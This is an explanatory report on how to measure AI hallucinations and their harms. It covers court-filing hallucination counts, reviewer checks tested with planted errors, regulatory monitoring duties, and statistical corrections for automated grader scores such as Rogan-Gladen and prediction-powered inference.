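The best-documented public example of counting harm comes from court filings. Lawyers and people representing themselves use chatbots to prepare legal arguments, and the chatbots sometimes invent cases. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin finds these decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

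eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the total rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December. But a running total can only rise, so it doesn't show whether the problem is getting worse. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" and cited the database's 239 cases involving American lawyers. Robert's quarterly counts for 2026 have since fallen from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

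Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. This is plausible, but the count depends on more than how often models invent cases. Someone has to use AI for a filing and fail to check the result. An opposing lawyer or a judge has to notice the invented case, the court has to mention it in a decision, and Charlotin has to find that decision. If models invented cases half as often but twice as many people used them for filings, the count could stay the same.

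Use of AI for legal work has probably grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at law firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Hicks also notes that most cases in the database involve people representing themselves, who may lack the training or paid research tools to check a citation. Filers may also be checking more. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new Florida rule that requires filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist. Such a rule could reduce the number of cases even if the models stayed the same.

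Better detection would raise the count, but eDiscovery Today doubts that it explains the growth in 2025, since it should also have revealed many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument is weaker than it seems, because judges and opposing lawyers check the filings in front of them and have little reason to return to cases that ended two years ago. They could have become much better at catching new fabrications without finding any old ones.

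Software could soon make detection much more thorough. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught every non-existent citation. GPT-5 also found more than ten citation mistakes in briefs written before lawyers had language models. If courts ran such a checker on every filing, the number of known cases might jump even if filers and chatbots made no more errors than before.

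Dividing documented hallucinations by the number of court cases underestimates how often AI-assisted filings contain hallucinations. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* estimates one documented hallucination for every 41,000 US cases since the start of 2023, or about 0.002%, but warns that this leaves out hallucinations that nobody caught and that the denominator includes filings written without AI.

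A full audit would not depend on who gets caught, but it is difficult in law. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports that Sobel, Liu and Park examined citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and detected no spike in invalid ones. About 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before generative AI became common. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and more each year. Both findings can be true. If a million citations already include 60,000 defective ones, another 1,000 raise the share only from 6% to 6.1%. Sobel and colleagues also found it very hard to tell AI inventions from human errors at this scale.

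In science, an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers did find a sharp rise in non-existent references after researchers began using language models widely (Yin, 2026, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*). A conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932. Checks by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them, so a count based on those checks would have been far too low. The legal count may also be too low, but we can't tell by how much from the science figures.

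### What counts as a case

Some entries in an incident count may not be hallucinations. In December 2026, Nebraska's supreme court found two fictitious citations in a lawyer's brief but did not establish where they came from, and the lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a tracker run by Axis Intelligence still included the case among its 48 documented AI incidents. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, and describes this as a judgement call.

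Counts of court cases involving AI problems can differ widely because their scopes differ. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 cases in October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), but it covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases. The Bureau's count is broader in that it includes misuse that may not involve hallucination. In one of its cases, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot turn interview transcripts into the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible, which was a serious misuse of AI whether or not Copilot invented anything.

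The counts are also a poor way to compare models. In October 2025, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analysed Charlotin's data on lawyers. Most decisions did not identify the AI tool, but half of those that did involved some version of ChatGPT. That may only reflect ChatGPT's popularity. To compare it with a rival, a researcher would need to know how many filings people had prepared with each.

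### Severity and delay

A harm count can include severity, which a hallucination rate leaves out. Charlotin records the sanction and any fine in each case, and a researcher could use the fines as weights. However, fines reflect the filer's conduct as well as the model's error. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine after lawyers cited at least six non-existent decisions, partly because they stood by the decisions when challenged. The same year, a man representing himself in Australia cited fictitious authorities and lost his appeal, but the court imposed no fine.

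Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found a similar pattern in New York, where at least six of 13 cases over a year involved people without lawyers and judges did not fine them heavily. Weighting by fines would therefore give little importance to the people who make up most of the database, some of whom may have lost a home or a job claim. The losses of the people affected would be a better weight, but judges rarely state in their decisions how much of a loss the hallucination caused.

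Companies can collect this information more easily by recording refunds and the staff time spent on each complaint, but a few expensive cases will dominate the total. If 200 customers each lose £2 because of a wrong fee and one loses £5,000 because of wrong tax advice, that one customer accounts for 93% of the losses. Such cases are also too rare to show a trend. A company that averages two a year will, by chance alone, have none in about one year in seven, and four or more about as often. It should investigate each serious case individually, and not take a year with few or none as proof that the system has improved.

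Delay makes harm counts harder to use. A user can flag an answer within seconds, but a customer may not discover that an answer gave the wrong deadline until the penalty arrives, and a court decision takes even longer. In its 2025 analysis, Stanford CIS left out a lawyer whom judges had already questioned about hallucinations because the court had not yet issued a written opinion.

The latest period can look better than it was because some cases are added late. Vaquill, a legal technology vendor, reports that the database contained 2,184 cases after its update of 10 October 2026. By 23 November it contained 150 more, but Robert reports only 117 cases for the fourth quarter up to that date, so at least 33 of the additions probably belong to earlier quarters. Part of the apparent decline in 2026 may disappear as more decisions are found.

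An operator can allow for delays in complaints by recording when the assistant gave each wrong answer as well as when the complaint arrived. If half of all complaints normally arrive within a month of the answer, and 40 have arrived within a month of March's answers, the operator should expect about 80 in total. This works only if customers take about as long to complain as they did before. It would badly underestimate the harm from a new kind of error that customers don't discover until the following year, such as wrong advice about a tax return.

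## The case for measuring whether checks are carried out

An organisation can measure its own safeguards, for example by counting how often a pharmacist checks an answer about drug doses before a patient sees it. These process indicators provide more data than harm counts, and provide it sooner. They let the organisation see a safeguard failing before anyone gets hurt, and they measure something it controls directly. A hospital that rents a model can decide who checks the output, even though it has no control over how often the model hallucinates.

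The argument comes from industries in which one failure can kill many people. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that most safeguards deteriorate over time and that chance often decides whether a failure is minor or catastrophic. A plant that has had no explosions may therefore have sound safeguards or may just have been lucky.

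Suppose two serious errors a year normally get past a health assistant's safeguards, and a breakdown in checking raises that to six. The company would still have a 22% chance of seeing no serious error in the next three months. If the breakdown is that staff are skipping checks, the company would see it the next morning in a daily count of completed checks.

### Six indicators

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Source of data |
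|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk outputs reviewed | High-risk outputs that a person reviewed before use | All high-risk outputs | Review log matched to output log |
| Citations opened and confirmed | Citations that a reviewer opened and found to support the claim | All citations in outputs due for review | Click records and reviewers' verdicts |
| Age of source documents | Documents used by the assistant that are past their review date | All documents used by the assistant | Search log and document dates |
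| Planted errors caught | Planted errors that reviewers identified | All planted errors sent to reviewers | List of planted errors |
| Time from report to correction | Confirmed errors that staff corrected within two days of the report | All confirmed errors reported at least two days ago | Error log |
| Errors turned into permanent tests | Confirmed errors that now have a test | All confirmed errors | Error log and test collection |

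The share of outputs reviewed depends on what counts as a review. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a tool that drafted 7,545 clinic notes. They formally evaluated 356 of the notes (4.7%) for safety. If they also read and signed the rest, as doctors normally do, the hospital could also have accurately reported that 100% of the notes were reviewed.

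The denominator can be wrong too. If an assistant gives 1,000 answers about drug doses, but the software that picks out high-risk answers recognises only 800 of them, staff who review 760 will appear to have covered 95% when they have covered 76%.

For citations, it helps to report both the share that reviewers open and the share of opened citations that support the claim. Suppose reviewers open 80 of 100 citations and find that 72 support the claim. The combined figure of 72% could fall because reviewers opened fewer citations or because the model cited worse sources, and a manager would respond differently to each.

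Click records are better evidence of checking than people's own accounts. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said they check AI output, for example against other websites. The survey couldn't show how often they did so or what they missed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, suggests looking at behaviour instead, such as whether users consulted a source, although someone can open a page without reading it.

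The limit on a document's age should depend on its subject, since a list of overdraft fees goes out of date faster than a page on the bank's history. Age should be measured from when someone last confirmed the content, because fixing a typo can make an old page look new.

The correction measure in the table includes errors that nobody has fixed yet. If staff correct six of ten errors within a day and leave four open for a month, the measure is 60%. The average time for corrected errors is at most one day, which sounds excellent but leaves out the four open errors.

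A permanent test should count only if the faulty version of the system fails it. Otherwise the test may not detect the error if it comes back.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Of the six indicators, the share of planted errors caught is the only one that measures how well reviewers check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, treats the share of incorrect output that reviewers catch as the most critical rate in human review. A team can estimate it as follows:

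1. Experts choose real outputs and confirm that they are correct.
2. The team inserts one known error into some of them, copying the kinds of error that past audits have found. It records the position and severity of each.
3. A second expert confirms that each change really is an error.
4. The team mixes the altered outputs with ordinary ones in the review queue.
5. Reviewers work as usual. A planted error counts as caught only if the reviewer identifies that error, not some other supposed fault.
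6. Software stops every altered output from leaving the queue, whatever the reviewer decides.
7. The team calculates the share of planted errors caught, and the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly flagged.

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 high-risk answers in a month and 300 of them are wrong. Staff review 95% of the answers, and the test shows that they catch 40% of planted errors. If they do equally well on real errors, the share they stop is:

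share reviewed × share caught = 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38

Of the 300 wrong answers, 285 go to reviewers, who catch 114. The other 171 pass review and 15 are never reviewed, so 186 wrong answers (62%) reach users. A dashboard that showed only the 95% review rate would not show how many errors get through. Reviewing every answer would stop six more errors, while raising the catch rate from 40% to 60% would stop 57 more.

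The 40% catch rate is an estimate. If it came from reviewers catching 20 of 50 planted errors, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%.

The catch rate also depends on which errors the team plants. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors into scientific papers and found that nearly every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant ones than of the subtle ones. A team could therefore raise its catch rate by planting easier errors, so it should report the rate for each level of difficulty separately. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged every paragraph might have scored well.

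The effort put into a check matters at least as much as whether it is carried out. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that each had one wrong figure or none. It caught 0% of the errors when it could look up no sources, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, yet a log could record all four kinds of review as complete. There were only 25 faulty drafts at each level, and human reviewers may behave differently.

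The experiment also included a simple way to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Each lookup took three minutes, so all nine took 27, and a missed error added 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking everything saves time overall if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. An organisation could substitute its own figures, although the harm from a dangerous drug dose would be hard to express in minutes.

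### Limits of planted errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that annotators' miss rates fell as the cases they were looking for became more common. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the cases when these made up 10% of the items. Adding annotators did not help in that condition, presumably because most of them were missing the same cases. If a team plants errors in a fifth of its outputs when only 2% are normally wrong, reviewers will probably become more alert, and the test will overstate the share of errors they normally catch. Planting errors in only 1% of outputs would avoid this, but the team would need 5,000 outputs to place 50 errors.

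Planted errors may also differ from real ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested automated graders on clinical notes from which the researchers had removed one fact. One method flagged 24.6% of the altered notes and 2.7% of the intact ones. On real notes from three commercial products, the same method flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which earlier checks had found nothing. The real notes were less complete than the test notes had been before editing, so the test results did not hold for them.

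Omissions are especially hard to plant because a note may mention the same fact twice. In that study, 44% of attempts to completely remove a fact failed verification. Omissions are also hard to find. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions.

The main ethical problem is that a planted error could hurt someone. A false allergy in a live patient record might affect treatment before anyone removes it, so a hospital should use copies of records in a separate queue, even if that makes the test less realistic. Reviewers should know that tests take place and what happens to the results, but not when the tests occur. It seems reasonable to use the results to improve training and workloads, but much less reasonable to discipline someone for missing two errors out of five. Tests also take time that reviewers could spend on real outputs.

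### How well people catch AI errors

Results on how well people detect hallucinations vary widely. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 participants judged 120 items each while researchers recorded their brain activity, and 84.29% of their answers were correct. That figure measures accuracy across all items, so it doesn't show what share of the hallucinations participants caught. If half of the items contained hallucinations, participants could have reached 84% by catching 70% of them and correctly accepting 98% of the sound items. Participants also had no competing tasks, unlike a nurse with a full waiting room.

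*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy, falling to 44.2% in complex cases.

The 2025 study *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* came closer to ordinary work. Six physicians wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented passage, which described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. That is encouraging, but it is a single error, and a fairly conspicuous one for anyone who knew how the patient had been treated.

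*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects other teams' results on how well people detect omissions. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, 12 radiologists found 42% to 92% of missing words, with a mean of 61.8%. A missing word is easier to notice than a missing fact because the sentence may no longer make sense without it.

People may do even worse when the AI's answer influences their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The task involved images, not text,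 and the first 10 suggestions were all correct to build trust, but a reviewer who has seen hundreds of good answers from an assistant is in a similar position.

Some evidence also supports review. According to *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, misheard words are probably easier to spot than plausible inventions by generative AI.

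With results this varied, an organisation has to measure its own catch rate rather than take one from the literature. The 40% in the worked example is pessimistic but not absurd. Design can make checking easier. Blanchard and colleagues found that source citations tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase it. General warnings that AI makes mistakes had weak and mixed effects. However, most of the studies they reviewed recorded only whether people relied on an answer, and few measured whether people checked it.

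### Checks that prevent nothing

The main objection to process indicators is that staff can complete every check and prevent nothing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court case in which invented precedents got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, which relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. Two qualified parties had handled the document before the error came to light. (Reviewers who have to meet a quota may check even less carefully, which is part of the problem with targets.)

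Some checks could not have worked even if people had done them perfectly. *From Process to Evidence* points out that a reviewer can compare a citation with legal records, but nothing in a brief shows that a controlling precedent is missing, so someone has to redo the research to find it. A firm could therefore confirm every citation and still lose because of a precedent the assistant never mentioned.

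HSE's reply is what it calls "dual assurance": each critical safeguard gets both a process indicator and an outcome indicator, which HSE calls leading and lagging. For generative AI, the pairs might be:

| Process indicator | Paired outcome indicator |
|---|---|
| High-risk outputs reviewed | Errors that an independent audit finds in reviewed outputs |
| Citations opened and confirmed | Unsupported citations in outputs that users received |
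| Age of source documents | Wrong answers that repeat outdated documents |
| Planted errors caught | Real errors discovered after review |
| Time from report to correction | Users who received the same error after the first report |
| Errors turned into permanent tests | Corrected errors that come back |

In the worked example, a random audit of 3,000 answers after review would find about 56 errors. If reviewers had caught every error in the answers they checked, it would find four or five. The audit would expose the weak reviews even though coverage stayed at 95%.

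HSE's outcome measure can count near misses as well as injuries, provided they show that an important safeguard failed. This gives an organisation far more cases to learn from than lawsuits or deaths would. HSE also recommends choosing the outcome measure first and then identifying the steps that must go right to achieve that outcome, so a company is less likely to count clicks merely because its software records them.

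Pairing is a good answer to the objection, but it means that process indicators can't be used alone, and it requires the audits that a company may have hoped to avoid. The indicators also don't guarantee a warning. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, cautions that leading metrics do not predict the future. Whewell (2012), in *Performance Indicators*, a paper on offshore oil and gas, argued that no indicator improves safety by itself and that what matters is how senior managers use it. For instance, a company might decide in advance to stop its assistant from answering dose questions whenever reviewers catch fewer than 70% of planted errors.

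### What regulators ask organisations to monitor

Official texts call for monitoring after release but leave the choice of hallucination metric to the organisation. In the United States, the NIST report by Rao and colleagues identifies gaps and open questions, and quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods. NIST's voluntary 2024 Generative AI Profile recommends verifying sources and citations during ongoing monitoring. This recommendation is close to one of the six indicators, but the profile sets no formula or acceptable rate.

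The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency encouraged manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after release, and in September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure performance in real use. FDA guidance is not binding even in its final form, and the draft does not prescribe a hallucination rate.

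The EU AI Act is binding and requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee them and report serious incidents. Providers must run their own monitoring and state the system's accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify an accuracy metric. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 for most uses. Many ordinary chatbots are not high-risk and mainly have to meet transparency rules, such as telling users they are dealing with AI.

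Courts may give organisations a stronger reason to keep records of their checks. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. From this case and the sanctions against lawyers, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that responsibility seems to depend on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, not only on whether they warned that it might be wrong.

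## Can an automated grader's score be turned into a true error rate?

Supporters of automated grading argue that an operator can measure a grader's mistakes on a sample of outputs that people have also labelled, then correct the score, much as epidemiologists correct the results of an imperfect medical test. Critics object that graders miss whole classes of failure, and that no correction can restore errors a grader never detects. The arithmetic is sound, simple and nearly 50 years old, but the correction is only as accurate as its inputs. When hallucinations are rare, the human labels used to calculate those inputs may give a better estimate by themselves.

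### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 40 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations. The grader correctly flags 32 of the 40 hallucinations and wrongly flags 48 (5%) of the 960 sound answers. These 80 flags give an apparent hallucination rate of 8%, when the true rate is 4%.

An operator sees only the 8% and has to work backwards. The apparent rate contains both kinds of flag:

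apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

The denominator is called Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags sound answers at the same rate as hallucinations. When J is 0, the formula divides by zero. No formula could recover the true rate in that case, because the grader flags the same share of outputs whatever the true rate is (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*).

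The sensitivity and specificity come from a calibration sample, a set of outputs that both people and the grader have labelled. An operator needs both numbers because, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out, a grader can get perfect sensitivity by flagging everything and perfect specificity by flagging nothing. Developers often publish simple agreement with people instead, which is as misleading here as it is between two human reviewers. The grader in the example agrees with people on 94.4% of answers, but one that passed everything would agree on 96%.

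### Why specificity matters so much

In the example, a small mistake about specificity changes the result a great deal, while a much larger mistake about sensitivity hardly matters.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate implied by an apparent rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 97% | 6.5% |
| 70% | 95% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 95% | 3.5% |

Specificity applies to the 960 sound answers and sensitivity only to the 40 hallucinations. Each point of specificity therefore adds or removes about 10 false flags per 1,000 answers, while the grader raises only 32 correct ones. As hallucinations become rarer, the share of flags that are false grows. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for records of pregnancy and harm to a fetus, which occur in about one in a thousand reports. At that rate, any specificity below 99.9% produces more false flags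 than there are real cases. An operator trying to count dangerous dosing errors could easily face the same problem.

Most calibration samples are too small to estimate specificity to within a percentage point. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, so the corrected rate is 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If none had, the corrected rate would be about 5.7%. If two had, it would be about −1%, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues report a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.4% estimate.

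The same thing has happened with hallucinations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommend items that are not in a shop's or website's catalogue. For films, the calibration sample contained only three such items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. An operator can see that a negative rate is wrong, but could not tell from the estimate alone that 1.4% is wrong when the true rate is 4%.

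The uncertainty therefore has to appear next to the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build their intervals on a standard formula for the variance:

variance = [a(1 − a)/n + t² × se(1 − se)/h + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/s] / J²

Here a is the apparent rate, t the corrected rate, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. The grader labelled n outputs, and the calibration sample contains h hallucinations and s sound outputs. In a simulation with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 human labels, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

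Suppose the operator in the example grades 10,000 answers and has people label a random 500, of which 20 are hallucinations and 480 are sound. The corrected rate is 4%, give or take 2.8 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the grader's specificity. Grading a million answers instead of 10,000 would narrow the margin only to 2.7 points, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the small human-labeled sample.

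Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, then labelling more of whichever kind of output adds most to the uncertainty. When hallucinations are rare, that usually means labelling more sound outputs. It is easy to collect too many hallucinations instead, because they are more interesting. Splitting the 500 labels evenly between the two kinds would widen the margin from 2.8 points to 3.5.

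### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the grader's rate without needing its sensitivity or specificity. The operator has people label a random sample of the system's outputs and measures the difference between the grader's rate and the rate people find on that sample. In the example, people find hallucinations in 4% of the 500 answers and the grader flags 8%, so the grader overstates the rate by four percentage points. The operator then subtracts four points from the grader's rate on the other 10,000 answers.

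A tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the grader to adjust them:

estimate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (grader's rate on all other outputs − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose the grader flags 9% of the labelled answers but 8% of the rest. The labelled sample was probably, by chance, slightly worse than average, so the human rate should come down slightly. The weight λ determines by how much. It is about 0.37 for the grader in the example. For a useless grader it would be close to 0, so the estimate would just be the human rate.

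Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for these methods. Applied to the example, with the same 500 human labels and 10,000 graded answers each time, they give these results:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw score | 8% | ±0.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4% | ±2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4% | ±2.1 points |
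| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 4% | ±1.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 4% | ±1.7 points |

The grader's raw score has the narrowest margin of error, but it is wrong. Two of the three corrections are less precise than using the human labels alone. The third, the tuned version, is more precise, but the gain is only equivalent to labelling about 190 more answers.

With a better grader, one with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the Rogan-Gladen margin falls to 1.1 points and the tuned margin to 0.9. Adding the grader then helps more than adding a thousand human labels. Rogan-Gladen beats human labels alone only if the grader is accurate enough. A condition derived by Lee and colleagues implies that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% when half of all outputs are wrong, and above about 96.6% when 4% are.

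Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers, and none was good enough to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair of models, a tenth of them labeled by humans. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which gives almost no information about a percentage. These graders were predicting people's preferences, and a grader with web access may well do better on facts. But corrections work best near 50%, where win rates often are and hallucination rates usually aren't.

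Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect. The proof assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones the operator wants to measure. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because operators often reuse an old calibration sample, and the true error rate may have changed since that sample was collected.

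If the true rate in the example doubles to 8% and the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the apparent rate rises to 11%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 8%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 7%, because it still subtracts four points even though the overstatement, which depends on the true rate, is now three. If instead the true rate stays at 4% but harder questions reduce the grader's specificity to 93%, both methods overestimate it, with Rogan-Gladen giving 6.6% and prediction-powered inference 5.9%.

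Operators that can afford new human labels every month should probably use the tuned method. Others can use Rogan-Gladen, but they have to assume that the grader's error rates haven't changed, which they can't check with the old labels.

### Comparing two models

Reusing a calibration sample after changing models can make a better model look much worse. Reuse is most tempting at this point because the company has already paid people to label the old model's answers and the grader is the same. Suppose the old model in the example has a true rate of 4% and the new one a true rate of 3%, but the new model's style leads the grader to flag 7% of its sound answers instead of 5%. The new model's apparent rate is 9.2%, which the old calibration converts to an estimated true rate of 5.6%.

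Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind with real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. In biology, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. The table shows what two graders' verdicts implied.

| Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
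|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared calibration sample | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a sample for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With the shared sample, the correction put the wrong model ahead. For Mistral Large, the 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points in Qwen's favour, which rules out a tie. The raw scores already had the order wrong, and the correction was bound to widen the gap, because when two models share a sensitivity and specificity, the formula divides the raw gap between them by J. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers, so a raw gap of 12.7 points became about 33.

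The assumption behind the shared sample was badly wrong, because Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 for Gemma's answers. Using separate calibration samples removed the false confidence but gave an interval of −64 to +53 points. The tuned method identified the right winner but overstated its lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with intervals. A clear difference means that the models can't share a calibration sample. The absence of one doesn't prove that they can. In mathematics the two models were almost equally accurate and the values of J were not clearly different, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind. (Fiedler and Lee and colleagues count a correct answer as the positive result, which swaps sensitivity and specificity, but J is the same either way.)

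Correcting each condition separately also requires large samples. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for two conditions of an experiment, with 48 human-labelled examples for each. The correction reduced the difference between the conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, closer to the 7.0 that the study's main rater found. But the interval around the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7, too wide to tell which condition was higher.

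### Testing whether the rate is below a limit

Sometimes an operator only needs to know whether the rate is below a limit, such as a contractual maximum of 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the limit instead of the score, by calculating the apparent rate the grader would give a system exactly at the limit. With the example's grader, a system with a true rate of 5% would have an apparent rate of 0.80 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 8.75%. The observed 8% is lower, so the system may be within the limit even though its raw score is above 5%.

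It has to be lower by enough to rule out luck. If L is the limit and L′ the converted limit, the pass mark that lets through a system at the limit only 5% of the time is:

pass mark = L′ − 1.645 × √[L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × se(1 − se)/h + (1 − L)² × sp(1 − sp)/s]

With 10,000 graded answers and the same 500 human labels, the pass mark is 7.0%, so the system fails. If the operator knew the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the last two terms would disappear, the pass mark would rise to 8.3% and the system would pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate these values the "Oracle Gap". The operator would need about 5,000 human labels for the system to pass, even narrowly.

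Here too, the human labels would work better without the grader. A test based only on the 500 labels passes a system if people find hallucinations in no more than about 3.4% of the labelled outputs. A system with a true rate of 3.4% therefore has an even chance of passing. When the test also uses the grader, the true rate must be 2.6% for the same chance. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a grader helps, and this grader falls far short of it. In their experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, capable graders did improve on human labels alone, although prediction-powered methods usually did better still.

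Feng and colleagues' method helps show why a system failed. If the cause is a large specificity term, the operator should label more sound answers or improve the grader before attributing the failure to the model. They caution that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures and very small calibration samples, so the method isn't suited to certifying that dangerous errors happen less than once in 10,000 answers.

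### Errors that a correction averages away

The critics' deeper objection, which more labels alone would not resolve, is that a grader's sensitivity varies by type of error. It may catch nearly every wrong date but miss every reply that contradicts something the user said four messages earlier. The measured sensitivity is an average over the errors in the calibration sample, so it stops being correct when the mix of errors changes.

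Suppose the grader in the example catches 80% of hallucinations because it catches every wrong fact but no contradictions. An update then triples the number of contradictions.

| Per 1,000 answers | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts, all flagged | 32 | 32 |
| Contradictions of earlier messages, none flagged | 8 | 24 |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged | 48 | 47 |
| Apparent rate | 8.0% | 7.9% |
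| Corrected rate | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| True rate | 4.0% | 5.6% |

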